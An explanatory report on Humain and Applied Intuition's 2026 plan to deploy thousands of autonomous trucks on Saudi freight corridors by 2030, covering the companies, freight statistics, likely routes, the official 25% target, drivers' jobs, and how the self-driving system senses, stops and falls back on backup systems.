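# Humain and Applied Intuition's plan for thousands of autonomous trucks in Saudi Arabia

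## What Humain and Applied Intuition announced

On 31 August 2026, Humain and Applied Intuition announced that they would put thousands of autonomous trucks on Saudi Arabia's main freight routes by 2030. Humain is a Saudi artificial intelligence company under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Applied Intuition is a Californian firm that makes software for vehicles. An autonomous truck has a system designed to do all the driving within set conditions, though a person may still sit in the cab. A driverless truck runs with nobody in the cab, and the announcement did not say how many of the trucks would be driverless.

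The companies announced the plan on the opening day of LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh that the Saudi communications ministry helps to organise. Humain had much other news that day. In Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026), Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, discusses data centres, computing power, chips and language models.

The core of the plan in Applied Intuition's *Building Physical AI at National Scale in Saudi Arabia* (2026) is to deploy the trucks "throughout key logistics corridors by 2030", at a scale that would make the network the world's largest of its kind. HUMAIN and Applied Intuition (2026) were more definite in the subheading of their joint press release, where they wrote of "beginning with the world's largest autonomous trucking network". No such network exists yet, so the claim is a forecast that depends as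 much on the size of rival fleets in 2030 as on what happens in Saudi Arabia.

The corridors are to link ports, industrial cities and distribution hubs, according to Ismail (2026) in *HUMAIN, Applied Intuition to deploy autonomous trucks across Saudi Arabia*. Applied Intuition will supply its Self-Driving System (SDS) and Vehicle OS, a software layer that links a vehicle's computers, controls and updates. Humain's role is less clear. According to Al Majalla's *A bold road* (2026), Humain will help take the project from trials to a large working network, which could mean anything from finding customers to running the depots.

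The truck network is the first phase of the plan and the first major project in Humain's strategy for physical AI, the companies' term for AI that controls machines. Later phases "will explore" robotaxis (self-driving taxis), ports, mining and other industries. This is a much weaker commitment than deployment, and the companies gave no dates for it.

Applied Intuition also said that it had an office in Riyadh, was hiring a local team, and was opening the office "with trucks already on the ground". The office is new. In a March 2026 company profile, Applied Intuition listed its headquarters and eleven other offices, none of them in the Middle East. The company did not say how many trucks were in Saudi Arabia, who had built them, or whether any had yet driven autonomously on a Saudi road.

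### The two companies

The PIF launched Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as its chairman, according to Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain set to launch voice-controlled OS* (2025). Its main business is building data centres and selling the use of them. Converge Digest reported that its plans at launch also included Arabic large language models, a marketplace for AI agents, and physical AI built with Nvidia's simulation software. In May 2026 HUMAIN (2026) announced that it would take HUMAIN ONE, a system companies use to build and supervise AI agents, to markets abroad with Amazon's cloud division. It has also invested in the video-generation start-up Luma AI and formed a data-centre venture with the chipmaker AMD and the network-equipment maker Cisco. Hauling freight is new to the company. Bloomberg News' *Saudi AI firm Humain, Applied Intuition partner on self-driving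 trucks* (2026) describes the deal as part of a search for practical uses of AI that fit national priorities, at a time when the Iran war has nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and made the Red Sea coast a vital alternative route.

Applied Intuition is the older of the two companies. Qasar Younis, its chief executive, founded it with Peter Ludwig in 2017. It sorts its products into three groups: tools and infrastructure, operating systems, and autonomy. The tools include simulators, which let engineers test driving software in computer-generated traffic before it is used on a road. By its own count, its customers include eighteen of the twenty largest carmakers, as well as the US military. It launched its own driving product, SDS, only in 2025, for passenger cars, and then extended it to trucks, mining and construction. Its longest-standing expertise is therefore in helping other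 firms develop and test vehicles, but the Saudi plan relies on its newer driving software.

The two chief executives described the goal slightly differently. Amin told Bloomberg that the aim was to "make this region the first to deploy autonomous trucking at scale". Younis said that deployments usually start with a few vehicles or a single route, but that this plan aimed to transform a whole country's freight network. That is the end goal, and the companies will still have to start with some trucks on a particular road.

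### How the deal came about

The earliest public contact between the Saudi government and Applied Intuition was the previous autumn. MCIT's *Minister of Communications Holds Meeting with Applied Intuition* (2025), a notice from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology dated 13 October, records that the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met Younis in San Francisco during an official visit to the United States. They discussed simulation and testing for autonomous vehicles. The notice contains nothing about trucks, freight or Humain. Ten and a half months later, Humain and Applied Intuition announced the plan at a conference that Alswaha's ministry co-organises. Neither company has described what part the ministry played between the meeting and the announcement.

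Humain also made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia to work on autonomous transport in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East, as *HUMAIN expands Saudi AI ambitions with NVIDIA Robotaxi partnership* (Ismail, 2026) reported on 2 June 2026. The work will be based on DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's package of onboard computers and sensors, which carmakers and software firms use to build self-driving vehicles. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, NVIDIA bring Robotaxi-ready platform to Middle East* says Humain will lead the platform's entry into the region. Nvidia calls Hyperion "Level 4-ready", which means that a vehicle built on it has the equipment needed for a high grade of automation, though its software may not have been shown to be safe without a driver.

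Humain has two robotaxi partners, Nvidia since June and Applied Intuition for a later phase of the August plan. The deals need not conflict, since one firm's driving software can run on another firm's computers. But the companies have not explained how the two deals relate, or whether the trucks will use Nvidia's platform.

The Transport General Authority, the Saudi transport regulator, has a target of making 25% of goods vehicles autonomous by 2030, which predates both deals. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous mobility* (2023) reported the target three years before the announcement.

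### One journey by autonomous truck

Readers need a few terms from vehicle automation to judge the plan, and an example trip shows how they connect. Suppose a container lands at Jeddah, on the Red Sea, and has to reach a warehouse in Riyadh, roughly 950 km inland. The companies have not named this or any other route.

In hub-to-hub trucking, an autonomous truck drives the long, repetitive highway stretch and people drive the rest. On a trip from Jeddah to Riyadh, a human driver would take the container from the port to a yard on the edge of Jeddah. An autonomous truck would then pull the trailer along the highway for about twelve hours at 80 km/h to a second yard outside Riyadh, where another human driver would collect it for the last few kilometres. The autonomous truck would therefore avoid loading bays, pedestrians and tight corners. Aurora, an American autonomous trucking company, hands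 trailers over to local drivers at yards near city limits, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Al Majalla expects the Saudi network to begin the same way, on long routes between major hubs, with people still driving in cities, ports and warehouses.

On the highway stretch, the system drives within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours the developer has designed it to handle. For the Jeddah truck, the domain might consist of approved highway sections, a top speed, driving by day and night, and a minimum distance at which the sensors must still be able to detect a stopped car. The developer chooses these conditions and can expand them as the evidence grows.

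Now let a dust storm blow up halfway, thick enough to take the truck outside that domain. What happens next depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5:

- At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road all the time and is responsible throughout.
- At Level 3 the system does the driving and the person may look away, but must take over when the system asks.
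- At Level 4 the system has to cope without human help inside its domain. When the storm comes it must bring the truck to a safe stop by itself, for instance on the hard shoulder, and nobody in the cab needs to be awake, or there at all.
- At Level 5 the system could drive anywhere a human could, in any conditions. No truck does this.

A driverless truck needs Level 4 automation. If it stops, staff in a control centre may still help through remote assistance. They view the road through the truck's cameras and send it guidance, such as confirmation that the way ahead is clear, but they don't steer it.

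Before developers trust a system to run like this, they put a safety driver in the cab to watch it and take over when needed. Safety officers already ride in autonomous passenger vehicles in Riyadh, in a twelve-month pilot with 13 pickup and drop-off points, according to the Saudi Gazette. On a freight route, a safety driver removes much of the commercial benefit, because the haulier still pays someone to sit in the cab and that person still has to sleep.

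Loose use of "Level 4" can hide this stage. Applied Intuition writes that it is "running L4 trucking" with the truck maker Isuzu in Japan. Al Majalla reports that the same trucks carry a safety driver on a 450 km route, in a programme intended to reach Level 4. Both descriptions can be defended, since the SAE level refers to what a system is designed to do, and a developer may test a Level 4 design with a person on board. But a reader who sees only the company's phrase could easily assume that the cabs are empty.

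### What the companies left open

Al Majalla reports that the announcement omits the total number of trucks, how many will enter service each year, who will build and own them, how much money will be invested, and which routes will come first.

"Thousands" of trucks could mean 2,000 or 9,000. Saudi Arabia has about half a million goods trucks by Al Majalla's figures, so the plan could cover between 0.4% and nearly 2% of the national fleet. Either would be a remarkable number of autonomous trucks by present standards, but far short of the official 25% target.

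The date is just as imprecise. "By 2030" can mean before the year begins, which gives the companies three years and four months from the announcement, or before it ends, which gives them another year. That extra year matters because most of the trucks could arrive in it if the fleet has to grow quickly. Al Majalla takes the target to be the end of 2030, but its closing paragraph allows "less than four years", which fits only the earlier reading. In *شاحنات ذاتية القيادة لنقل البضائع عبر مدن المملكة بحلول 2030* (2026), an Arabic report from the day of the announcement, the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 wrote that the companies would *start* operating thousands of trucks by 2030. On that wording, large-scale service could begin in 2030.

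Applied Intuition argues that autonomous trucks "don't stop when a driver's shift ends", and Amin also spoke of thousands of vehicles working around the clock. These benefits suggest driverless trucks. However, the stated target is only a number of autonomous trucks, which the companies could reach with a safety driver in every one. Such a fleet might well be the largest in the world and still save very little on labour.

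Whoever owns the trucks carries the risk if they sit idle. Al Majalla sets out three possibilities: logistics firms buy the trucks, they pay for an "electronic driver" as a service, or Humain and its partners build their own fleet and sell transport. Applied Intuition's account of the deal mentions no haulier or cargo owner as a customer, so there is no outside indication of which option the companies prefer.

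Humain and Applied Intuition have not named a truck manufacturer, which is a practical problem. Driving software has to control the steering and brakes, and a truck with nobody in it needs backups for both. A manufacturer has to build thousands of trucks with these features. Isuzu is Applied Intuition's partner in Japan, but the companies have not said that Isuzu will supply the Saudi fleet.

The plan sets no yearly targets, such as 50 trucks in 2027 and 500 in 2028, so outsiders will be unable to tell whether it is behind schedule until 2030, with one possible exception.

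### "Within a year"

The exception came two days after the announcement, on 2 September 2026, when Arabian Gulf Business Insight (AGBI), a business news outlet, published a report headlined "Humain's autonomous trucks 'on Saudi roads within a year'". The inner quotation marks indicate that AGBI was quoting someone, but the headline doesn't include the speaker's name, the number of trucks or a route. Applied Intuition lists the headline among the press coverage on its *News & Insights* page, which suggests that the company is at least comfortable with the timeframe.

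Taken at face value, the statement puts the first trucks on the road by early September 2027. This is a modest promise, since one truck on one highway with a safety driver aboard would fulfill it. If trucks were to reach Saudi roads within a year, those "already on the ground" in August were probably not yet hauling freight on them.

There have been few public signs of progress since then. Between 6 October and 17 November, the same *News & Insights* page gained eleven items, including a contract with the US Navy, work with Honda and Nissan, and a farm sprayer that the company had made autonomous in 30 days. None concerned the Saudi trucks. This is weak evidence of delay, because a company that is importing vehicles, mapping roads and applying for permits has little to announce in the first three months. More importantly, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that Humain was turning to outside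 investment as the kingdom reined in its spending, so Humain may have new backers before the first trucks are due.

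## Saudi road freight and the routes the trucks would run

The first autonomous trucks will join a large industry of mostly small firms. Al Majalla gives the commonly cited figures of about half a million goods trucks, some 18,000 licensed companies and more than 300,000 drivers. The number of companies is the most reliable of the three. TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia readies 500,000-truck fleet for smooth GCC freight movement* reports that the Transport General Authority (TGA) put it at 18,500 in a wartime statement. The average company has fewer than 30 trucks, so to place thousands of autonomous trucks with existing hauliers, Humain would need either many customers or a few unusually large ones.

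The size of the truck fleet is less certain. The TGA's statement gave "over 500,000" trucks, and Rakan Al-Otaishan, chairman of the hauliers' national committee, also estimated about 500,000 in Arab News' *Initiative to connect Gulf companies with approved transport providers in Saudi Arabia* (2026). But in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, المهجري (2026) reported only 313,000 vehicles in heavy commercial transport, in *313 ألف مركبة تعمل بنشاط النقل الثقيل التجاري*. The figures probably count different kinds of vehicles. Official road freight statistics from the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT, 2025) cover light transport and truck rental as well as ordinary haulage, and a total that includes light trucks will be far higher than one for heavy vehicles alone. Since the plan is about long-distance freight, 313,000 is probably the better comparison.

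The driver figure is based on licences issued, and some licence holders may have changed jobs or left the country. It is also hard to reconcile with the larger fleet figure, since 300,000 drivers for 500,000 trucks would leave two in five trucks without a driver. The figure of 313,000 heavy vehicles is a closer match, with nearly one driver per vehicle.

### The likely corridors

Humain and Applied Intuition have not named any routes, so the corridors below are guesses based on the locations of ports, factories and cities. All of them use divided highways, and the distances are approximate.

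| Route | Distance | Terrain | Likely cargo | Freight railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeddah–Riyadh | 950 km | Mountain climb near Taif, then desert plateau | Imported containers, food, consumer goods | None |
| Dammam–Riyadh | 400 km | Flat desert and a belt of sand dunes | Containers, plastics, building materials | Yes, to a dry port in Riyadh |
| Yanbu–Riyadh, through Medina and Qassim | 1,050 km | Coastal hills, then desert plateau | Petrochemicals and other factory goods | None |
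| Jeddah–Dammam, through Riyadh | 1,350 km | The first two routes joined | Imports for the east and the Gulf states | East of Riyadh only |

Jeddah to Riyadh is the most obvious route. It connects the main Red Sea container port to the capital, and no railway competes for the cargo, though the government has long planned one. Hub-to-hub trucking also needs yards, and the Jeddah end has plenty of logistics space. In 2024 the Makkah region, which includes Jeddah, had 20.4 million of the 34.6 million square metres in the kingdom's active logistics centres, according to the newspaper Okaz.

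The mountains are the hard part of this route. A loaded truck has to climb from sea level to the plateau around Taif and control its speed on the way back down. At first, the companies could keep autonomous trucks off the slope by putting the western yard beyond Taif. Human drivers would handle the slope, and the autonomous trucks would still have more than 700 km of highway.

The route from Dammam to Riyadh is easier to drive, but automation would bring less benefit there. The trip takes about five hours at 80 km/h, which one person can drive in a shift, so eliminating the driver's need for rest is less of an advantage. Trains also carry containers from Dammam's port to Riyadh. But the Eastern Province, which includes Dammam, has the largest share of the national truck fleet, according to Al-Otaishan, because of its industry and its borders with the Gulf states. A short route with many trucks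 could suit a first trial, since each vehicle could make a return trip in a day and engineers would see the same road repeatedly.

Yanbu, on the Red Sea, and Jubail, on the Gulf about 100 km up the coast from Dammam, are industrial cities that produce petrochemicals. The companies would have to decide whether early autonomous trucks should carry dangerous goods at all. Packaged plastics would be a simpler start than tankers of chemicals.

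Rail competes with trucks less than official statements suggest. Saudi Gazette's *Al-Jasser* (2025) reported that the transport minister, Saleh Al-Jasser, expected trains to carry about 30 million tons of freight in 2025 and remove 1.5 to 2 million trucks from the roads. Those "trucks" must be truckloads of 15 to 20 tons each, since the country's haulage fleet has nowhere near 2 million trucks. The 30 million tons is almost double the official 2024 total of 15.6 million tons, reported in SceneNow's *Train Passengers Soar 41% in Saudi Arabia to 42.7 Million in 2024*. Nearly two-thirds of the 2024 freight was bauxite and phosphates, which would not travel in a container truck from Jeddah.

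Later statistics make the minister's figure harder to accept. Akhbaar24's *ارتفاع ركاب القطارات داخل المدن إلى 145.4 مليونًا في 2025* reports that rail freight grew by only 3.6% in 2025, to 17 billion tonne-kilometres (one tonne carried one kilometre). Tonnage could have doubled that year only if the average journey length had roughly halved. More likely, the minister counted cargo that the statisticians leave out.

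Hauliers have another way to move more freight with each driver. On 30 August 2026, the day before Humain's announcement, Ajel News' *Transport authority launches permits for double-trailer trucks outside cities* (2026) reported that companies could now apply online to run trucks with two trailers on roads outside urban areas. This lets one driver haul two loads on the kind of highway that suits an autonomous truck, without new driving technology.

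Official policy gives two weak hints about the routes. The TGA's wartime freight effort is part of a Logistics Corridors Programme, which Al-Jasser launched in Jeddah. The programme aims to link ports, industrial cities and logistics zones, which closely matches Applied Intuition's description of the truck network, but the companies have not said that the two are connected. In 2025 Omaimah Bamasag, the TGA's deputy for transport enablement, announced that five cities were "self-driving friendly", with infrastructure for autonomous trucks and other vehicles, according to Gulf News' *Riyadh to launch self-driving taxis soon*. However, the condition of the highways between cities matters more for hub-to-hub trucking.

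### How the Iran war changed the flow of freight

Ships from the open ocean can reach Dammam and Jubail, on the Gulf coast, only through the Strait of Hormuz. Jeddah and Yanbu are on the Red Sea, so when the war nearly closed the strait, importers could land goods there and send them overland to Riyadh, the Eastern Province and neighbouring Gulf states. By March 2026 the TGA was directing trucks between the western ports and regional routes, according to GDN Online's *Saudi Arabia readies 500,000 truck fleet for smooth GCC freight movement*.

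A small shift of cargo from sea to land would create a lot of work for trucks. Saudi ports took in 114.3 million tons of cargo in 2025 (GASTAT, 2026). Road freight across the kingdom's land borders came to 26.8 million tons that year, according to Akhbaar24's *70.7 مليون راكب عبر المنافذ البرية خلال 2025*. If a tenth of the inbound sea cargo needed an extra trip across the country, it would fill about 570,000 truckloads of 20 tons each.

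The Roads General Authority, which runs some 73,000 km of road outside cities, estimates that trucks made 42.1 million highway trips in the first nine months of 2026, up 32% from 31.8 million in the same months of 2025. Al-Eqtisadiah's *الاعتماد على النقل البري يصعد برحلات الشاحنات على طرق السعودية 32%* (2026), which obtained the data, links the rise to the trouble in Hormuz and to greater use of land routes between Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states and other Arab markets. The figures exclude trips within cities.

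The war cannot explain all of this increase, because road traffic was already growing quickly. The number of trucks and other vehicles passing through Saudi customs posts rose by 24% in 2025, to 4.7 million, according to Arab News' *Trucks and vehicles crossing Saudi customs borders up 24% in 2025* (2026). Cross-border road tonnage rose by only about 4% that year, from the 25.7 million tons in Okaz's figures for 2024. Vehicle counts can evidently grow much faster than cargo, so freight may have grown by less than the 32% increase in trips.

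Trucks made about 154,000 highway trips a day in those nine months, 38,000 more than a year earlier. If Humain had 9,000 autonomous trucks and each made one long trip a day, they would account for about 6% of the total. With 2,000 trucks, the share would be just over 1%. The increase in daily trips in 2026 was at least four times the number even the larger fleet would make.

Hauliers met part of the new demand with old vehicles. Nowlun's *Saudi Transport Authority Extends Truck Operational Age to 22 Years* (2026) reported that the TGA had raised the maximum age of a freight truck to 22 years for six months, until 25 September 2026, to add capacity without forcing owners to replace their trucks immediately. Autonomous trucks arriving from 2027 onwards cannot relieve the shortage as quickly.

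The Red Sea route is also dangerous. By late August, the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, had attacked tankers using it, according to Bloomberg News. Ships from Asia normally reach Jeddah through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait beside Yemen, while ships from Europe can come through the Suez Canal. If the attacks spread to container ships, Asian cargo would have to sail around Africa or go elsewhere. In late November, Al-Eqtisadiah still described both straits as a challenge for shipping through Saudi ports.

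The war strengthens the case for running the trucks on the western corridors but makes traffic there harder to forecast. If Hormuz reopens before 2030, much of the cargo for the Eastern Province and the Gulf will return to Dammam and other Gulf ports, leaving little reason to haul it 1,350 km from Jeddah. Traffic from Jeddah to Riyadh should fall less, because Riyadh needs goods from the west in peacetime too. The companies can move trucks to another corridor, but they would first have to prepare and test the system there.

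### The target of 25% by 2030

The TGA's land transport strategy, part of the National Transport and Logistics Strategy, sets the official target for autonomous goods vehicles. One of the earliest public accounts of the target is *Omaimah Bamasag (TGA) on Saudi's autonomous vehicles drive* (2023), an interview by the consultancy Arthur D. Little that a trade website published in March 2023. Bamasag spoke of targets that "aspire to convert" about 15% of public transport vehicles and 25% of goods vehicles into autonomous vehicles by 2030.

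The wording changed as others repeated it. Reporting on the same interview, The National (2023) wrote that the kingdom had "set a target" of converting a quarter of goods vehicles, which is firmer than an aspiration. In October 2023, Bamasag used the phrase "aim to transition" in an article for the World Economic Forum. The summary at the top of Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s self-driving push is transforming transport* (2025) said the vehicles would become "fully autonomous", but the article below it said only "autonomous". In 2026, Al Majalla wrote of "equipping" 25% of freight vehicles with autonomous-driving technologies.

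These versions describe very different fleets. Even a Level 2 truck, whose driver has to watch the road, is equipped with some autonomous-driving technology, while "fully autonomous" suggests at least Level 4. Bamasag's original words are closer to "fully autonomous", since a vehicle converted into an autonomous vehicle should be able to drive itself, but they didn't include an SAE level. *Integrating Autonomous Mobility into the Transport System* (2024), the World Economic Forum's white paper on Saudi Arabia, outlines the land transport strategy but doesn't mention the 25% figure.

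In the 2023 interview, Bamasag was inclined to agree with a global prediction that commercial operation at Levels 4 and 5 would arrive around 2038, eight years after the target's deadline. Bamasag did expect buses, taxis "and perhaps trucks" to come sooner, because they run between known places on known routes. This was right about trucks, as Aurora began commercial driverless trucking in Texas in 2025. But a regulator who expected the technology to mature in 2038 is unlikely to have seen the target of a quarter of all trucks by 2030 as a firm forecast.

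In numbers, 25% of 500,000 trucks is 125,000. If the target covers only the 313,000 heavy vehicles, it is about 78,000. Humain's "thousands" fall far short of either:

| Humain's fleet | Share of a 125,000-truck target | Share of a 78,000-truck target |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 trucks | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5,000 trucks | 4% | 6.4% |
| 9,000 trucks | 7.2% | 11.5% |

The official target of 125,000 autonomous trucks is unlikely to be met, given how few trucks Saudi Arabia imports. It imported 13,600 heavy and light trucks in the first quarter of 2026, down 41% from 23,000 a year earlier, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *اكتفاء سوقي يهبط بواردات السعودية من الشاحنات 41 %* (2026). Industry specialists told the newspaper that the market had enough trucks after years of buying for the kingdom's giant construction projects. At the first-quarter rate, the country would import about 218,000 trucks from January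 2027 to the end of 2030, and more than half of them would have to be autonomous to meet the target.

The imported trucks were worth about 1.5 billion riyals, or roughly 110,000 riyals ($29,000) each. That is far too little for a new heavy tractor unit, so many of them must have been light or second-hand. At the same rate of imports, 9,000 autonomous trucks over four years would be about 4% of the total. The Saudi market could absorb that many if somebody builds them and the system works.

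The TGA could try to close the gap by requiring hauliers to buy autonomous trucks. Bamasag said in 2023 that imposing rules would be "very easy" for the authority, but that it first had to check for harmful effects. Effects on current truck drivers are among the most likely.

### What would happen to the drivers

Many of Saudi Arabia's truck drivers are foreign nationals, according to Al Majalla, which doesn't give a percentage. The magazine expects them to keep working for some time, driving the local legs of each trip and taking over in any conditions the autonomous system cannot handle.

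Humain's fleet would have a small effect on total employment. Al Majalla suggests that an autonomous truck could work up to 20 hours a day, against 8 to 10 for an ordinary one, so each driverless truck might do the work of two drivers. At that rate, 9,000 trucks would replace up to 18,000 drivers, or 6% of the 300,000 licence holders, and 2,000 trucks would replace up to 4,000. These are upper limits because local legs at each end would need drivers, freight may keep growing, and a truck with a safety driver replaces nobody. The official target would have a larger effect. If a quarter of the trucks ran without drivers, about 75,000 people could lose their present work, even if the trucks kept to ordinary hours.

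The job losses would be mainly among long-distance drivers. A job moving trailers around Jeddah is not an easy replacement for one on the highway, since it may be in a different city, with a different employer and different pay. Foreign drivers can't wait as long for a new job, because their right to live in the kingdom generally depends on having one there.

The new jobs may go to people other than the current drivers. Al Majalla reports a view that autonomous trucking will create work "better suited to Saudi workers", including remote monitoring, maintenance, digital mapping, accident analysis and cybersecurity. Applied Intuition promises "high-value jobs" in running and expanding the fleets. Neither Humain nor Applied Intuition has said how many jobs there will be. Remote monitoring saves labour only if one person can look after several trucks, so it would employ fewer people than the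 driving it replaces.

Employing citizens is an established aim of Saudi transport policy. The state's Human Resources Development Fund helped 74,000 Saudis into transport and logistics jobs between 2020 and mid-2025, according to its *Empowering 74,000 in the Transport and Logistics Sector* (2025), but that total does not count truck drivers separately. The World Economic Forum's white paper names drivers' job losses as a threat to public trust and suggests retraining programmes. Humain and Applied Intuition have announced no such programmes for the drivers their trucks might replace.

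## How the self-driving system works

A driverless truck needs a system that can do everything a driver does on the highway, and do it early enough to stop a heavy load. For example, the Jeddah truck might be crossing the plateau east of Taif at 80 km/h, fully loaded, with a car broken down in its lane a few hundred metres ahead.

Applied Intuition has published a good deal about SDS, but little of it is specific to highway trucks. *Advancing autonomous trucking in Japan*, a case study of the company's work with Isuzu, lists perception, prediction, planning and control as the functions SDS performs on Isuzu's heavy trucks, but doesn't explain how. The company's fullest account of its sensors is about mine and quarry trucks. General practice in the field is therefore a better guide to most of the steps in highway driving.

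### From the sensors to the brakes

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser pulses and radio waves from the surroundings | Images, 3D points and speeds | Glare, darkness, dirt, or a surface that reflects poorly |
| Locating the truck | Satellite signals, motion sensors, wheel rotation and often a map | Position and heading | Lost signal, or a map that no longer matches the road |
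| Detection and tracking | Sensor data from successive moments | A list of objects with their type, position and speed | A missed object, a false one, or a wrong speed |
| Prediction | Tracked objects and the road layout | Likely movements over the next few seconds | A manoeuvre that the software rated as very unlikely |
| Planning | Predicted movements, the route and traffic rules | A path and speed for the truck | An unsafe path, often because of an error in an earlier step |
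| Control | The planned path and the truck's speed and weight | Steering, engine and brake commands | A truck that responds differently than expected, for instance on loose sand |

Autonomous trucks usually carry several types of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is the main sensor on the trucks described in Applied Intuition's *How Do Autonomous Haul Trucks 'See'?* (2026). Some materials absorb so much of the light that lidar can miss them. Cameras help tell a person from a rock but struggle in low light. Radar measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the truck, but some objects return only a weak signal. In June 2026 the software that combines radar with the other sensors was "still catching up", and several of the company's programmes had left full integration for later.

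Radar has trouble identifying a stopped car because speed alone does not distinguish it from signs, barriers and bridges, which are also stationary. Distance also makes the car harder for lidar and cameras to detect. At 200 m, a car 1.8 m wide spans only about half a degree of the view. A lidar that takes a reading every 0.1 degrees would get about five points across the car, compared with about 20 at 50 m.

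SDS has no fixed set of sensors. In Applied Intuition's *Why Autonomy at Scale Requires a Platform with Hardware Flexibility* (2026), cameras are the main sensors, radar is optional, and vehicle makers can add lidar for higher levels of autonomy. The car version in Japan uses neither lidar nor high-definition maps, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Applied Intuition expands self-driving system into Japan's demanding automotive market*. Applied Intuition (2026) mentions upgraded sensors and "long sensing requirements for highway driving" for its newest trucks with Isuzu, but gives no range in metres. According to Vision Systems Design's *Bot Auto Sends Autonomous Truck on Successful Driverless Run*, a highway truck from the American developer Bot Auto has five lidars and fifteen cameras, which suggests how much equipment a driverless truck may need.

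The truck also has to know its position to within a fraction of a lane. *いすゞ自動車の自動運転への取り組み*, a set of slides by 三澤 on Isuzu's autonomous vehicles, puts the space on each side of a heavy truck in its lane at about 0.5 m, against 0.8 m for a car. At 80 km/h, an uncorrected one-degree error in heading would use up that half metre in 1.3 seconds. Satellite positioning alone is not accurate or reliable enough, so the software combines it with motion sensors, wheel rotation and what the other sensors detect, such as lane markings.

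Next, the software has to recognise the broken-down car and work out that it isn't moving, which takes several successive readings. If it wrongly estimated the car's speed at 60 km/h, the truck, travelling at 80 km/h, would seem to be closing the gap at only 20 km/h and would brake far too late. The software then predicts what could happen next. The car may stay where it is, but its driver may step out into the road, and a van in the next lane may move over.

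Applied Intuition says its haul-truck software plans by comparing thousands of possible paths and scoring them on safety, progress and whether the truck can physically follow them. The aim is to steer around obstacles that would make other systems stop. The company wants SDS to solve 99% of the scenarios it meets and to have a defined fallback for the other 1%. It doesn't say what counts as a scenario, which greatly affects how often trucks would need the fallback. If a truck met 100 scenarios between Jeddah and Riyadh, it would need the fallback about once per trip.

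The software need not have a separate part for each of the six steps. In an end-to-end design, a large neural network learns to go from sensor data to a driving path, instead of engineers programming each step by hand. The newest Isuzu trucks and the car version of SDS both use an end-to-end model. Such a model can learn cues that no engineer would have thought to list, but its mistakes are harder to trace. Applied Intuition promises that the car version "preserves traceability". Some developers also add fixed rules as a check on what the network has learned. Bot Auto has rules for when vehicles or pedestrians block the route, and 三澤's slides describe Isuzu's next-generation highway truck as a mix of AI and rules. The slides don't name the software supplier, so it is unclear whether that mix is SDS.

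### How far ahead a loaded truck must look

The distance a truck needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is how quickly it slows down, in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. Because speed is squared in the second term, a truck that goes twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake.

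In Isuzu's measurements, a loaded 25-tonne truck needs about 45 m to brake to a stop from 80 km/h, the same truck needs 35 m when empty, and a car needs 24 m, according to 三澤. Since 80 km/h is 22.2 m/s, the loaded truck decelerates at 22.2²/(2 × 45), or about 5.5 m/s². Assuming a one-second delay before braking, it travels another 22 m, for a total stopping distance of 67 m.

That is an emergency stop in a truck about 12 m long. The Saudi trucks will probably be longer and heavier, as a picture on Applied Intuition's *News & Insights* page shows a "HUMAIN-branded semi-truck", meaning a tractor that pulls a separate trailer. Braking at the limit can also shift the load or cause a crash with the vehicle behind, so a good system would brake more gently whenever it had room. The next figures use the same one-second delay:

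| Type of stop | From 80 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, dry road (5.5 m/s²) | 67 m | 98 m |
| Firm (3 m/s²) | 105 m | 156 m |
| Gentle, or on a slippery surface (2 m/s²) | 146 m | 221 m |

The sensors have to reach further than this. If the software needs a second to confirm that the car is real and stationary, and the truck should stop 20 m short of it, that adds 42 m at 80 km/h. To stop gently, the truck therefore needs to detect the car about 190 m away at 80 km/h, or about 270 m away at 100 km/h. Developers have long known that highway trucks need to detect objects further away than city vehicles do, and Waymo's *Designed to Deliver* (2021) gave this as a reason for fitting long-range sensors to the trucks Waymo was then testing. The sensors also need this range for dark, low objects such as a strip of burst tyre, which are much harder to detect than a car.

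On a 6% descent, gravity reduces a truck's deceleration by about 0.6 m/s², so a firm stop from 80 km/h takes about 125 m instead of 105 m. This is another reason to start the autonomous stretch east of the mountains near Taif.

If the truck cannot stop in time, it could change lanes, but its weight makes that difficult too. A loaded Isuzu truck takes about 42 seconds to reach 80 km/h from a standstill, while a car takes 7. At a steady rate of acceleration, the truck would cover about 470 m in that time. So if it stops behind the broken-down car, it needs a very long gap in the traffic to pull out.

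An articulated truck, one with a separate trailer, also bends in the middle. On a curve, the trailer's wheels run closer to the inside than the tractor's, and the software has to leave room for them. Under hard braking on a slippery road, the trailer can push the tractor sideways until the two fold together, which drivers call jackknifing. The trailer blocks much of the view behind. The truck may pull a different trailer on every trip, and the trailer's weight and the state of its brakes may change too. The control software has to estimate those differences and adjust, because a brake command that suits an empty trailer will be too weak for a full one.

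### Backup systems and remote assistance

If the power steering fails, a driver can still turn the wheel with effort. A truck with nobody aboard needs a second way to steer and brake, with its own power supply and control computer. These backups have to work at least until the truck stops, which takes about 15 seconds and 165 m from 80 km/h when braking gently at 1.5 m/s². They need to last longer if the truck first has to reach a safe place to pull over.

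Much of this equipment has to come from the truck maker. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Daimler's Redundant Chassis for Autonomous-Truck Operation* (2021) describes a Freightliner that Daimler designed to handle the failure of a critical system and to work with other firms' driving software. Daimler's subsidiary Torc now runs its software on an autonomous-ready Freightliner with this kind of chassis, according to Torc's *Scaling Physical AI for Autonomous Trucking Today*. Applied Intuition mentions backup sensors and computers in its newest Isuzu trucks, but not backup brakes or steering. In the autonomous-bus section of 三澤's slides, Isuzu listed backup vehicle systems among the problems it still had to solve.

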